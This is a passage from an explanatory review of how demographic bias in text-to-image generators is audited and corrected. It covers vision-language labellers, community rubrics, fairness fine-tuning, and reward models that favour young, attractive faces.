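| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.1% | 0.2% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 41.7% | 0.0% |

Open stereotypes and pity were much rarer, at under 14% for every model. Speculation was most common for sensory and cognitive conditions such as autism, at 72.6% across the models. One model cited a man's "slurred speech" as evidence of a speech impediment, although it had only a still picture of him holding a cup.

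An auditor who asks "Could this person have a speech impairment?" may therefore get a confident answer that nothing in the picture supports. The added instruction is easy to add and helped every model, but GPT-4o's refusal rate stayed at about 41%. If an audit drops refused pictures, and the model refuses more often when a disability is visible, the count of disabled people will be too low.

The synthetic pictures weren't chosen to show disabilities, so the audit can't measure how often a model misses a wheelchair. It also didn't use yes-or-no questions, which might invite less speculation. The language model that compared the descriptions wasn't given the pictures. Its ratings of speculation agreed well with those of human annotators (kappa = 0.72), but the researchers checked only 120 responses, all about vision impairment. The ratings behind the high rate for autism and similar conditions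 were therefore unchecked.

Panda and colleagues also told five openly available models to imagine that a person had a disability and to pick one of nine types at random. Vision and mobility impairments were often among the top three choices. An auditor who asked "Which disability does this person have?" could therefore mistake a labeller's bias towards mobility impairments for the generator's. Asking what the person is sitting on or holding would avoid suggesting an answer.

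### Gloomy pictures of mental disorders

Human and software ratings can also differ on which of two generators is worse. In their second experiment, Tian and colleagues generated 100 pictures with each of SDXL and DALL-E 3 for bipolar disorder, depression and anxiety disorders. BLIP, an older vision-language model, answered questions about the setting's atmosphere, the picture's overall mood and the person's emotion. Its answers were mostly single words such as "calm" or "sad", which a program trained on tweets then classified as negative, neutral or positive.

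| Question | SDXL: negative | SDXL: positive | DALL-E 3: negative | DALL-E 3: positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere of the setting | 26.7% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Overall mood | 99.3% | 0.7% | 88.0% | 10.0% |
| Person's emotion | 2.7% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 5.7% |

SDXL's pictures were more negative on all three questions. The researchers then showed three people pairs of pictures, one from each generator, and asked which was more negative. The raters chose DALL-E 3's picture in 66 of 93 judgements.

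The three raters had low agreement (kappa 0.27), and one accounted for much of DALL-E 3's lead by choosing it in 27 of 31 pairs. The other two chose it in 19 and 20 pairs, and either result alone could be chance. But the majority chose DALL-E 3 in 24 of the 31 pairs, and random choices would produce a result this lopsided in either direction only about 0.3% of the time. The raters' preference is probably real, although three people can't represent viewers in general. Tian and colleagues didn't screen them for disability, so the result doesn't show how people with these conditions would see the pictures.

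Tian and colleagues suggest that BLIP focused on faces and missed dark backgrounds, slumped postures and isolation. That fits DALL-E 3's pictures, which often had these features. Alternatively, the two tests may have measured different things. BLIP's answers show how many pictures are negative, while the raters judged which of two pictures is more negative. If nearly all of SDXL's pictures were mildly gloomy, and most of DALL-E 3's were very gloomy but a few were cheerful, both results would be correct. Asking BLIP to compare the same pairs would have shown whether this was the reason.

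The software and the raters agreed on a larger difference, as both rated pictures of mental disorders more negative than pictures of blind, deaf or mobility-impaired people. The raters chose the mental disorder as more negative in 46 of 48 judgements for SDXL and 41 of 48 for DALL-E 3. A labeller may therefore be good enough to detect a large contrast within one generator's pictures but not to rank two similar generators.

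### Rubrics written by communities

An auditor can give a model a list of specific requirements instead of asking it whether a picture is good. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, developed such lists in workshops with 27 people. Ten were blind or low-vision people in the UK, nine came from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and eight from neighbouring Kerala. Each group discussed pictures of two objects that matter to it, and the researchers turned the points of agreement into yes-or-no criteria.

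For a guide cane, the criteria require a long, partly white stick with a tip at the bottom. They rule out bent handles, wooden walking sticks and stripes that make it look like a candy cane. A picture passes only if it meets every criterion. The rubric omits points on which participants disagreed, such as red reflective tape.

GPT-4o's own rubrics show why the workshops were useful. Its rubric for a braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille, required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. Its rubric for the Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, was much closer to the community's.

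The researchers then generated 50 pictures of each object with five generators, including GPT Image-1. GPT-4o and a member of the research team each applied the community rubrics to all 300 pictures. The kappa values in the table are approximate because they are calculated from the published shares.

| Object | Passed by a person | Passed by GPT-4o | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 0.67 |
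| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 0.27 |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 12% | 78% | 0.14 |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 21% | 84% | 0.40 |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 0.57 |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 17% | 83% | 0.00 |

Agreement of 78 to 88% is less impressive than it sounds because most of the pictures were bad. A program that rejected every picture would have agreed with the person 92% of the time on braille notetakers and 100% of the time on the racing boat. It would have matched or beaten GPT-4o on every object except the guide cane. For braille notetakers, GPT-4o's count of good pictures was two and a half times too high, which would make the generators look much better than they are.

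The human labels also suggest that generators have improved since DALL-E 2, which drew no valid guide canes, though more than half of the newer pictures still break at least one rule. The studies used different standards, so the results aren't directly comparable.

GPT-4o's reliability varied widely between criteria. It agreed with the person in 98% of cases on whether a cane was white, but in only 39% on whether braille cells were valid. Agreement was above 80% for 44% of the 48 criteria and below 50% for 10% of them. GPT-4o did worst on shapes, spatial arrangements and materials, many of which the communities considered especially important. For example, a braille display with impossible cells is unreadable. An auditor could use the model to judge the colour of the cane and have people check the braille.

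The human labels have limits too. When a researcher applied the rubrics to the workshop pictures, the labels matched the participants' majority view for over 80% of the pictures, but the researchers had used those same judgements to write the rubrics. Participants disagreed with one another about a third of the pictures. All six rubrics cover objects on their own, so it remains untested whether a model could apply a community's rubric to pictures of people, where posture, expression and setting also matter.

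### Validating a labeller for each attribute

Before using a model's counts, an auditor should have people label a sample of the audit's own pictures and compare their labels with the model's separately for each attribute. A model that labels gender well may still identify white canes poorly. The comparison should report sensitivity and specificity instead of a single agreement rate.

Measuring a sensitivity of about 0.90 to within five percentage points takes roughly 140 pictures that contain the marker. The auditor can generate these with identity prompts, but the resulting pictures often show obvious, stereotyped markers, so the model may do worse on subtle ones. The auditor should therefore add any examples that people find among pictures made with the audit's neutral prompts. Specificity has to be measured on the neutral-prompt pictures, since the false alarms will come from them.

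The question, the human labellers and the difficult cases depend on the attribute:

| Attribute | What to ask the model | Who should label the sample | Cases the sample should include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | How old the person looks, in years | Viewers of different ages | Faces near the edge of each age band, especially from 50 to 65 |
| Disability | Whether a particular device is visible | People who use the device | Similar objects, badly drawn devices and people without any |
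| Religious dress | What covers the head or hangs from the neck | People who know the garment or symbol | Woollen hats, work headgear and regional turbans |
| Body size | Which figure on a drawn scale is closest | Several raters, who can answer "can't tell" | Loose clothes, seated people and cropped bodies |

The auditor should check each age band separately, because a low average error could hide a gap like the one in LLaVA's labels for ages 55 to 64. The auditor should also check whether the model tends to place fat people too low on the body-size scale.

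Judgements about mood or dignity also need a check that human raters agree with one another. If they barely agree, as in the experiment with SDXL and DALL-E 3, there is no reliable answer to test the vision-language model against. The auditor can then publish the distribution of the raters' answers, or replace the question with more specific ones, such as whether the person is alone or the room is dark.

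The validation should cover every generator in a comparison. If the labeller misses 10% of one generator's headscarves and 40% of another's, the audit will report a difference even if both generators draw the same number. The validation also has to cover the labeller's "unknown" answers and refusals. The auditor should count these for each attribute and have people label the images involved. Companies update the models they host, so the auditor should record the labeller's exact version and rerun it on the human-labelled sample whenever the version changes.

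## What happens to unmeasured attributes when a generator is corrected

Once a developer uses an audit's result to correct a generator, the developer aims to improve the score and can do so without changing anything the audit left out. Smith and colleagues warn that fairness targets are prone to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim for it. For example, a generator can draw equal numbers of women and men and still depict women badly.

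Attributes that a correction doesn't target may improve, stay the same or get worse. Finding out requires measuring them before and after the correction, which few researchers do. According to Smith and colleagues, researchers who propose corrections often choose their own metrics, which can hide damage elsewhere. Smith and colleagues ask for benchmarks that also count negative side effects.

### Adding words to the prompt

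The simplest correction leaves the image model unchanged and uses software that detects when a prompt mentions a person and adds words such as "female" or "Latino" to some of the requests. If a service receives 100 requests for "photo of a gardener" and adds "woman" to half and "man" to the other half, the gender gap closes, provided the generator follows the prompts. The added words don't mention age, so the number of older gardeners depends on how often the generator draws older women and older men.

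In July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique for correcting DALL-E 2's output when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts* reproduces later DALL-E instructions, which mention descent and gender. Neither the announcement nor these instructions mention age, disability, religion or body size. An auditor would need a current product's hidden instructions to learn which attributes it varies, and the company can change those instructions at any time.

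The added words can also bring in other traits. In Alsudais's study, prompts that named a country often produced traditional clothing. A service that added "Middle Eastern" to balance race might therefore unintentionally produce more headscarves and robes. This is an inference, because none of the experiments discussed here measured religious dress before and after a correction.

### Training against a classifier

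Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, corrected the generator itself. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to draw men and women equally often, and likewise four racial groups, when a prompt names an occupation. The training repeats five steps:

1. The generator draws a batch of pictures from one prompt.
2. A program crops each picture to the largest face.
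3. A classifier estimates the probability that the face belongs to each group.
4. The method assigns each face a target group so that the batch matches the desired mix with as little change as possible.
5. The training adjusts the generator so that the classifier will place each face in its target group. Other terms in the calculation keep the pictures realistic and close to the originals.

Suppose a batch has four faces and the target is an even split between women and men. In step 4, the method goes through every possible random draw of four "woman" or "man" labels. For each draw, it gives the "woman" labels to the faces that the classifier rates most likely to be women. It then averages the results over all the draws.

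| Face | Classifier's probability of "woman" | How often the method assigns "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 94% |
| B | 30% | 69% |
| C | 20% | 31% |
| D | 10% | 6% |

The classifier currently rates Face B as more like a man, but the face's target is "woman", so the training pushes it toward "woman". If 69% is below the chosen confidence threshold, the method leaves the face's group alone.

The labels come from classifiers trained on FairFace and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The classifiers confused some of FairFace's racial categories, so Shen and colleagues merged white, Middle Eastern and Latino people into one group. A generator could therefore meet the race target without producing images of any Middle Eastern or Latino people. Shen and colleagues left out non-binary people partly because no suitable public dataset existed.

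The general method accepts any classifier, so in principle it could be applied to wheelchairs or headscarves. But without a classifier for an attribute, there is no probability to calculate in step 3 and nothing to train towards in step 5. Cropping images to the face would also remove wheelchairs and most signs of body size.

Correcting a generator with an unreliable classifier could make its pictures worse. When Shen and colleagues trained the part of the network that draws the picture, it became better at producing faces that the classifier labelled as one gender but people would see as the other. They recommend training the text encoder instead. A generator trained with a poor wheelchair detector might similarly learn to draw whatever the detector mistakes for a wheelchair, though nobody has tested that here.

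### A loss of older faces

Shen and colleagues also measured age, using FairFace's labels to divide people into "young" and "old" at about 39. They balanced only gender and race in one version, and added a target of 25% old people in another.

| Version | Gender gap | Race gap | People labelled "old" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.42 | 20.2% |
| Balanced for gender and race | 0.16 | 0.09 | 14.7% |
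| Balanced for gender and race, with an age target | 0.15 | 0.09 | 24.8% |

Balancing the generator's output by gender and race cut the share of older people by about a quarter. Adding age to the target reversed the loss without widening the gender or race gap. The gender gap is the difference between the shares of men and women, averaged over 50 test occupations, and the race gap is the average difference between every pair of racial groups. The share of older people varied widely between occupations, so other prompts might give a different result.

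A likely explanation is that gender and age are correlated in the training images:

share of old people = men × share of men who look old + women × share of women who look old

Suppose 80% of the people a generator draws are men, and 25% of the men and 5% of the women look old. Then 21% of all the people look old (0.80 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.05). If a correction makes the numbers of men and women equal but changes nothing else, that share drops to 15%. The drop in this invented example is close to the measured one, and other studies have found that generators draw older men more often than older women. But the published averages don't show age separately for men and women, so this explanation remains an inference.

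A fall in the total share of older people can also hide a gain. In the invented example, older men fall from 20% of all people to 12.5%, but older women, the group that the generator drew least often, rise from 1% to 2.5%.

Shen and colleagues applied the 25% age target within each combination of gender and race, because a generator could otherwise meet it by drawing young white women and old Black men.

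The side effect also depends on the method. Shen and colleagues tested four ways of correcting race alone and measured the effect on gender. Among them, "Ethical Intervention" adds a sentence about equality to the prompt, debiasVL removes group associations from the encoded prompt, and UCE edits the network's weights directly.

| Correction aimed at race | Race gap (originally 0.42) | Gender gap (originally 0.67) |
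|---|---|---|
| Ethical Intervention | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| UCE | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Shen and colleagues' method | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| debiasVL | 0.38 | 0.84 |

The gender gap narrowed with two methods and widened with the other two. The only method that substantially reduced the race gap slightly widened the gender gap.

### Estimating side effects in advance

*BiasConnect* covers gender, age, ethnicity, disability, body type, clothing, emotion and surroundings, but not religion. In a preliminary test, the researchers corrected each attribute separately for 26 occupations, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ITI-GEN, a method that adds learned signals to the encoded prompt. The corrected attribute usually improved, but other attributes got worse in 29.4% of cases.

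That percentage doesn't show how much worse the other attributes got, and some small changes in either direction would occur by chance. In about 70% of cases, they improved or stayed the same.

The main method estimates side effects without carrying out the correction. To see what balancing gender would do to age, the researchers generate 48 pictures each for prompts such as "a male musician" and "a female musician". The vision-language model MiniGPT-v2 labels everyone's age, and the researchers combine the two sets in equal parts. They then calculate

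sensitivity = distance from the target before − distance from the target after

A negative score means that correcting gender moves the age distribution further from the target, so whether a side effect counts as damage depends on the target. With only two age groups, the distance from the target is the absolute difference between the actual and desired share of old people. In the invented example, where the share falls from 21% to 15%, the score is 0.29 − 0.35 = −0.06 if the target is an even split of old and young, and 0.11 − 0.05 = +0.06 if the target is 10% old people.

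*Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues, 2025), a successor to *BiasConnect*, reports a case in which the score for a correction depended on the target. With equal shares as the target, diversifying the clothes of computer programmers improved one generator's clothing score by 0.88. When the target came from 48 real photographs, in which most programmers dressed informally, the score became −0.79.

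*BiasConnect* found that correcting one attribute could move another closer to equal shares or further from them. Balancing ethnicity among athletes moved gender about 20 percentage points further from an even split, because most of the South Asian athletes were men. Varying librarians' clothes also made their expressions more varied, because informally dressed librarians tended to look happy.

Balancing gender in Stable Diffusion's pictures of computer programmers reduced the variety of body types, while doing the same in a small set of internet photographs of them increased it. This is direct evidence, though from only one occupation, that correcting gender can narrow the range of bodies a generator draws. It also suggests that gender and body type are related differently in the generator's pictures than in real photographs.

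In images of doctors and nurses, changing disability affected more attributes than any other change did, and age was among the attributes affected most often. This fits the earlier finding that generators tend to draw disabled people as old.

The researchers compared their estimates with the results of applying ITI-GEN. The average correlation was 0.696, and the figures they list for individual occupations range from 0.399 for pharmacists to 0.997 for nurses. Labelling errors are a larger concern. When the researchers randomly changed 10% of MiniGPT-v2's answers, the scores shifted by 17.3%. Chinchure and colleagues estimated that the model's real error rate is above 10%, so a score for a single occupation could be quite inaccurate.

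### Correcting several attributes together

Some later methods cover more than gender, race and age. DebiasPI includes body type, and Shukla and colleagues' InterMit can work with all eight attributes in *BiasConnect*. InterMit lets the user choose attributes and give each a weight. It corrects the attribute whose correction should most reduce the weighted total of bias, measures the pictures again, and repeats until the total is low enough.

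In a test with two to five attributes per prompt, InterMit left an average bias of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.52 for ITI-GEN. It also needed fewer corrections, an average of 2.38 against 3.15 for ITI-GEN. The comparison favours InterMit somewhat, because ITI-GEN wasn't designed for more than three attributes. In one case, correcting ethnicity varied people's ages enough that age needed no separate correction.

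InterMit corrects the generator by changing prompts, so it doesn't need a classifier to steer training, though it still needs a vision-language model to label the results. An attribute with no weight doesn't count towards the total, so it can get worse while the total improves. InterMit can warn the user when this happens, but only for attributes the labelling model has checked.

### Scores that favour youth and thin faces

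Developers also train generators to score well on measures unrelated to fairness. A reward model rates how well a picture matches its prompt or how much people would like it, and an aesthetic model rates its visual appeal. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers use these ratings to select training images, train generators, choose the best of several pictures and compare models.

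Researchers tested what happens when a program repeatedly adjusts a picture's starting noise to raise the score a reward model gives it. The prompts didn't mention race, and the initial pictures showed people from several racial groups. With the reward model ImageReward, 76.1% of the people who weren't white at the start came out white, and with HPS the figure was 89.2%. This process could undo a correction for race. One test set contained faces that also varied in age, but the researchers analysed only race and gender.

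The best evidence on age and body size comes from Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*. They used software to edit 100 photographs of faces, strengthening or weakening one of 40 attributes at a time, which produced 16,000 images. The table shows how strongly each edit correlated with the scores from five reward models. A dash means the attribute wasn't among the model's five strongest correlations, though it may still have had an effect.

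| Reward model | "Attractive" | "Young" | "Chubby" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | +0.64 | +0.56 | – |
| HPSv2.1 | +0.68 | – | −0.58 |
| HPSv3 | +0.52 | +0.37 | −0.45 |
| MPS | +0.49 | – | −0.46 |
| ImageReward | +0.30 | – | – |

The preference probably comes from the people whose choices train these models. In one experiment, 47 participants tended to rank the faces they found more attractive as better pictures, even when they were comparing real photographs and had been told to judge only image quality.

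Mannering and colleagues then used the scores to steer generators. When they optimised 300 pictures for HPSv2.1, nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. Training another generator on PickScore also made its faces younger and more often female. The researchers didn't report body size after training, so a shift towards thinner people, unlike the shift towards youth, is only an inference from the scores.

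Optimisation could override the prompt. The attractiveness score of one generator's pictures of "an unattractive face" rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Optimisation might also override a request for an old or fat person, but the experiment didn't include such prompts.

Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, gives reasons for caution about edited and generated images. An aesthetic model seemed to prefer darker skin on generated faces, but on real photographs the effect was much smaller and reversed. Xu also made the torsos in 54 generated pictures wider or narrower. Scores fell after both changes, and they correlated with the amount of distortion (−0.396) but hardly at all with body width (+0.004). The test therefore does not show whether the model prefers thin bodies.

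Mannering and colleagues found that HPSv3 gives higher scores to attractive faces in real photographs. But neither "young" nor "chubby" was among the five best predictors of those scores, perhaps because "attractive" already captured much of their effect. The evidence on age and body size therefore comes mainly from edited faces. This is a serious weakness for judging how a model filters photographs, but it matters less for training, where the reward model scores generated pictures.

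The evidence on religion concerns the filtering of training data. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) audited the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which helped select training images for early versions of Stable Diffusion. The audit covered about 1.2 billion captioned images, of which a commonly used cut-off keeps roughly 625,000. The filter was more likely to keep images whose captions mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians, and tended to remove those that mentioned Jews or Muslims.

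The predictor may be reacting to the kind of picture instead of the people in it. It favours realistic paintings and photographs, and captions that mention Muslims may more often accompany other kinds of image. Taylor and colleagues didn't train a generator on the filtered images, so the idea that the filter makes generators draw fewer Muslims is still an inference.

Developers can reduce some of these preferences. Mannering and colleagues adjusted each score for how attractive a program rated the face. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this cut the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's score from 0.33 to 0.09. But the program has its own biases, and the published results don't show whether the preference for young or thin faces shrank too. Developers could also train on ratings from disability organisations, though these would cover only the communities that provide them.

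### Is a partial correction better than none?

The results from Shen and colleagues support correcting some attributes even when others can't be corrected yet. The gender gap fell by 0.51 and the race gap by 0.33, while the share of older people fell by 5.5 percentage points. A developer who waited for a reliable disability classifier before correcting gender would leave a large, known gap in place to avoid a side effect that may not occur.

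A gain for one group doesn't make up for another group's loss. A developer who reports only the improved scores may feel less pressure to look for losses elsewhere, but none of these experiments tested that prediction.

A partial correction is easier to defend if the developer checks the uncorrected attributes before and after. Checking them is much easier than correcting them, because training needs an automatic score for every picture, while a check needs only a sample that human coders can label. The lack of a classifier can therefore explain why a developer doesn't correct how the generator shows disability or religious dress, but it doesn't explain why nobody checks whether correcting other attributes has made those depictions worse.

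Researchers could test whether correction changes unmeasured attributes by comparing a generator before and after correction, using the same prompts and coders who don't know which version made each picture. They should repeat the training several times and include a version trained in the same way without a fairness target, because training alone can change who appears. They would need about 1,140 pictures per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in visible disability from 4% to 2%. If the correction is made through hidden prompt instructions, the developer would have to run the same test with the instructions on and off.

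Correcting gender and race first is reasonable if losses in representation stay within limits set beforehand for each attribute, across several current generators. If the same group keeps losing representation, as older people did in Shen and colleagues' experiment, developers should add the relevant attribute to the target before they release the corrected version.
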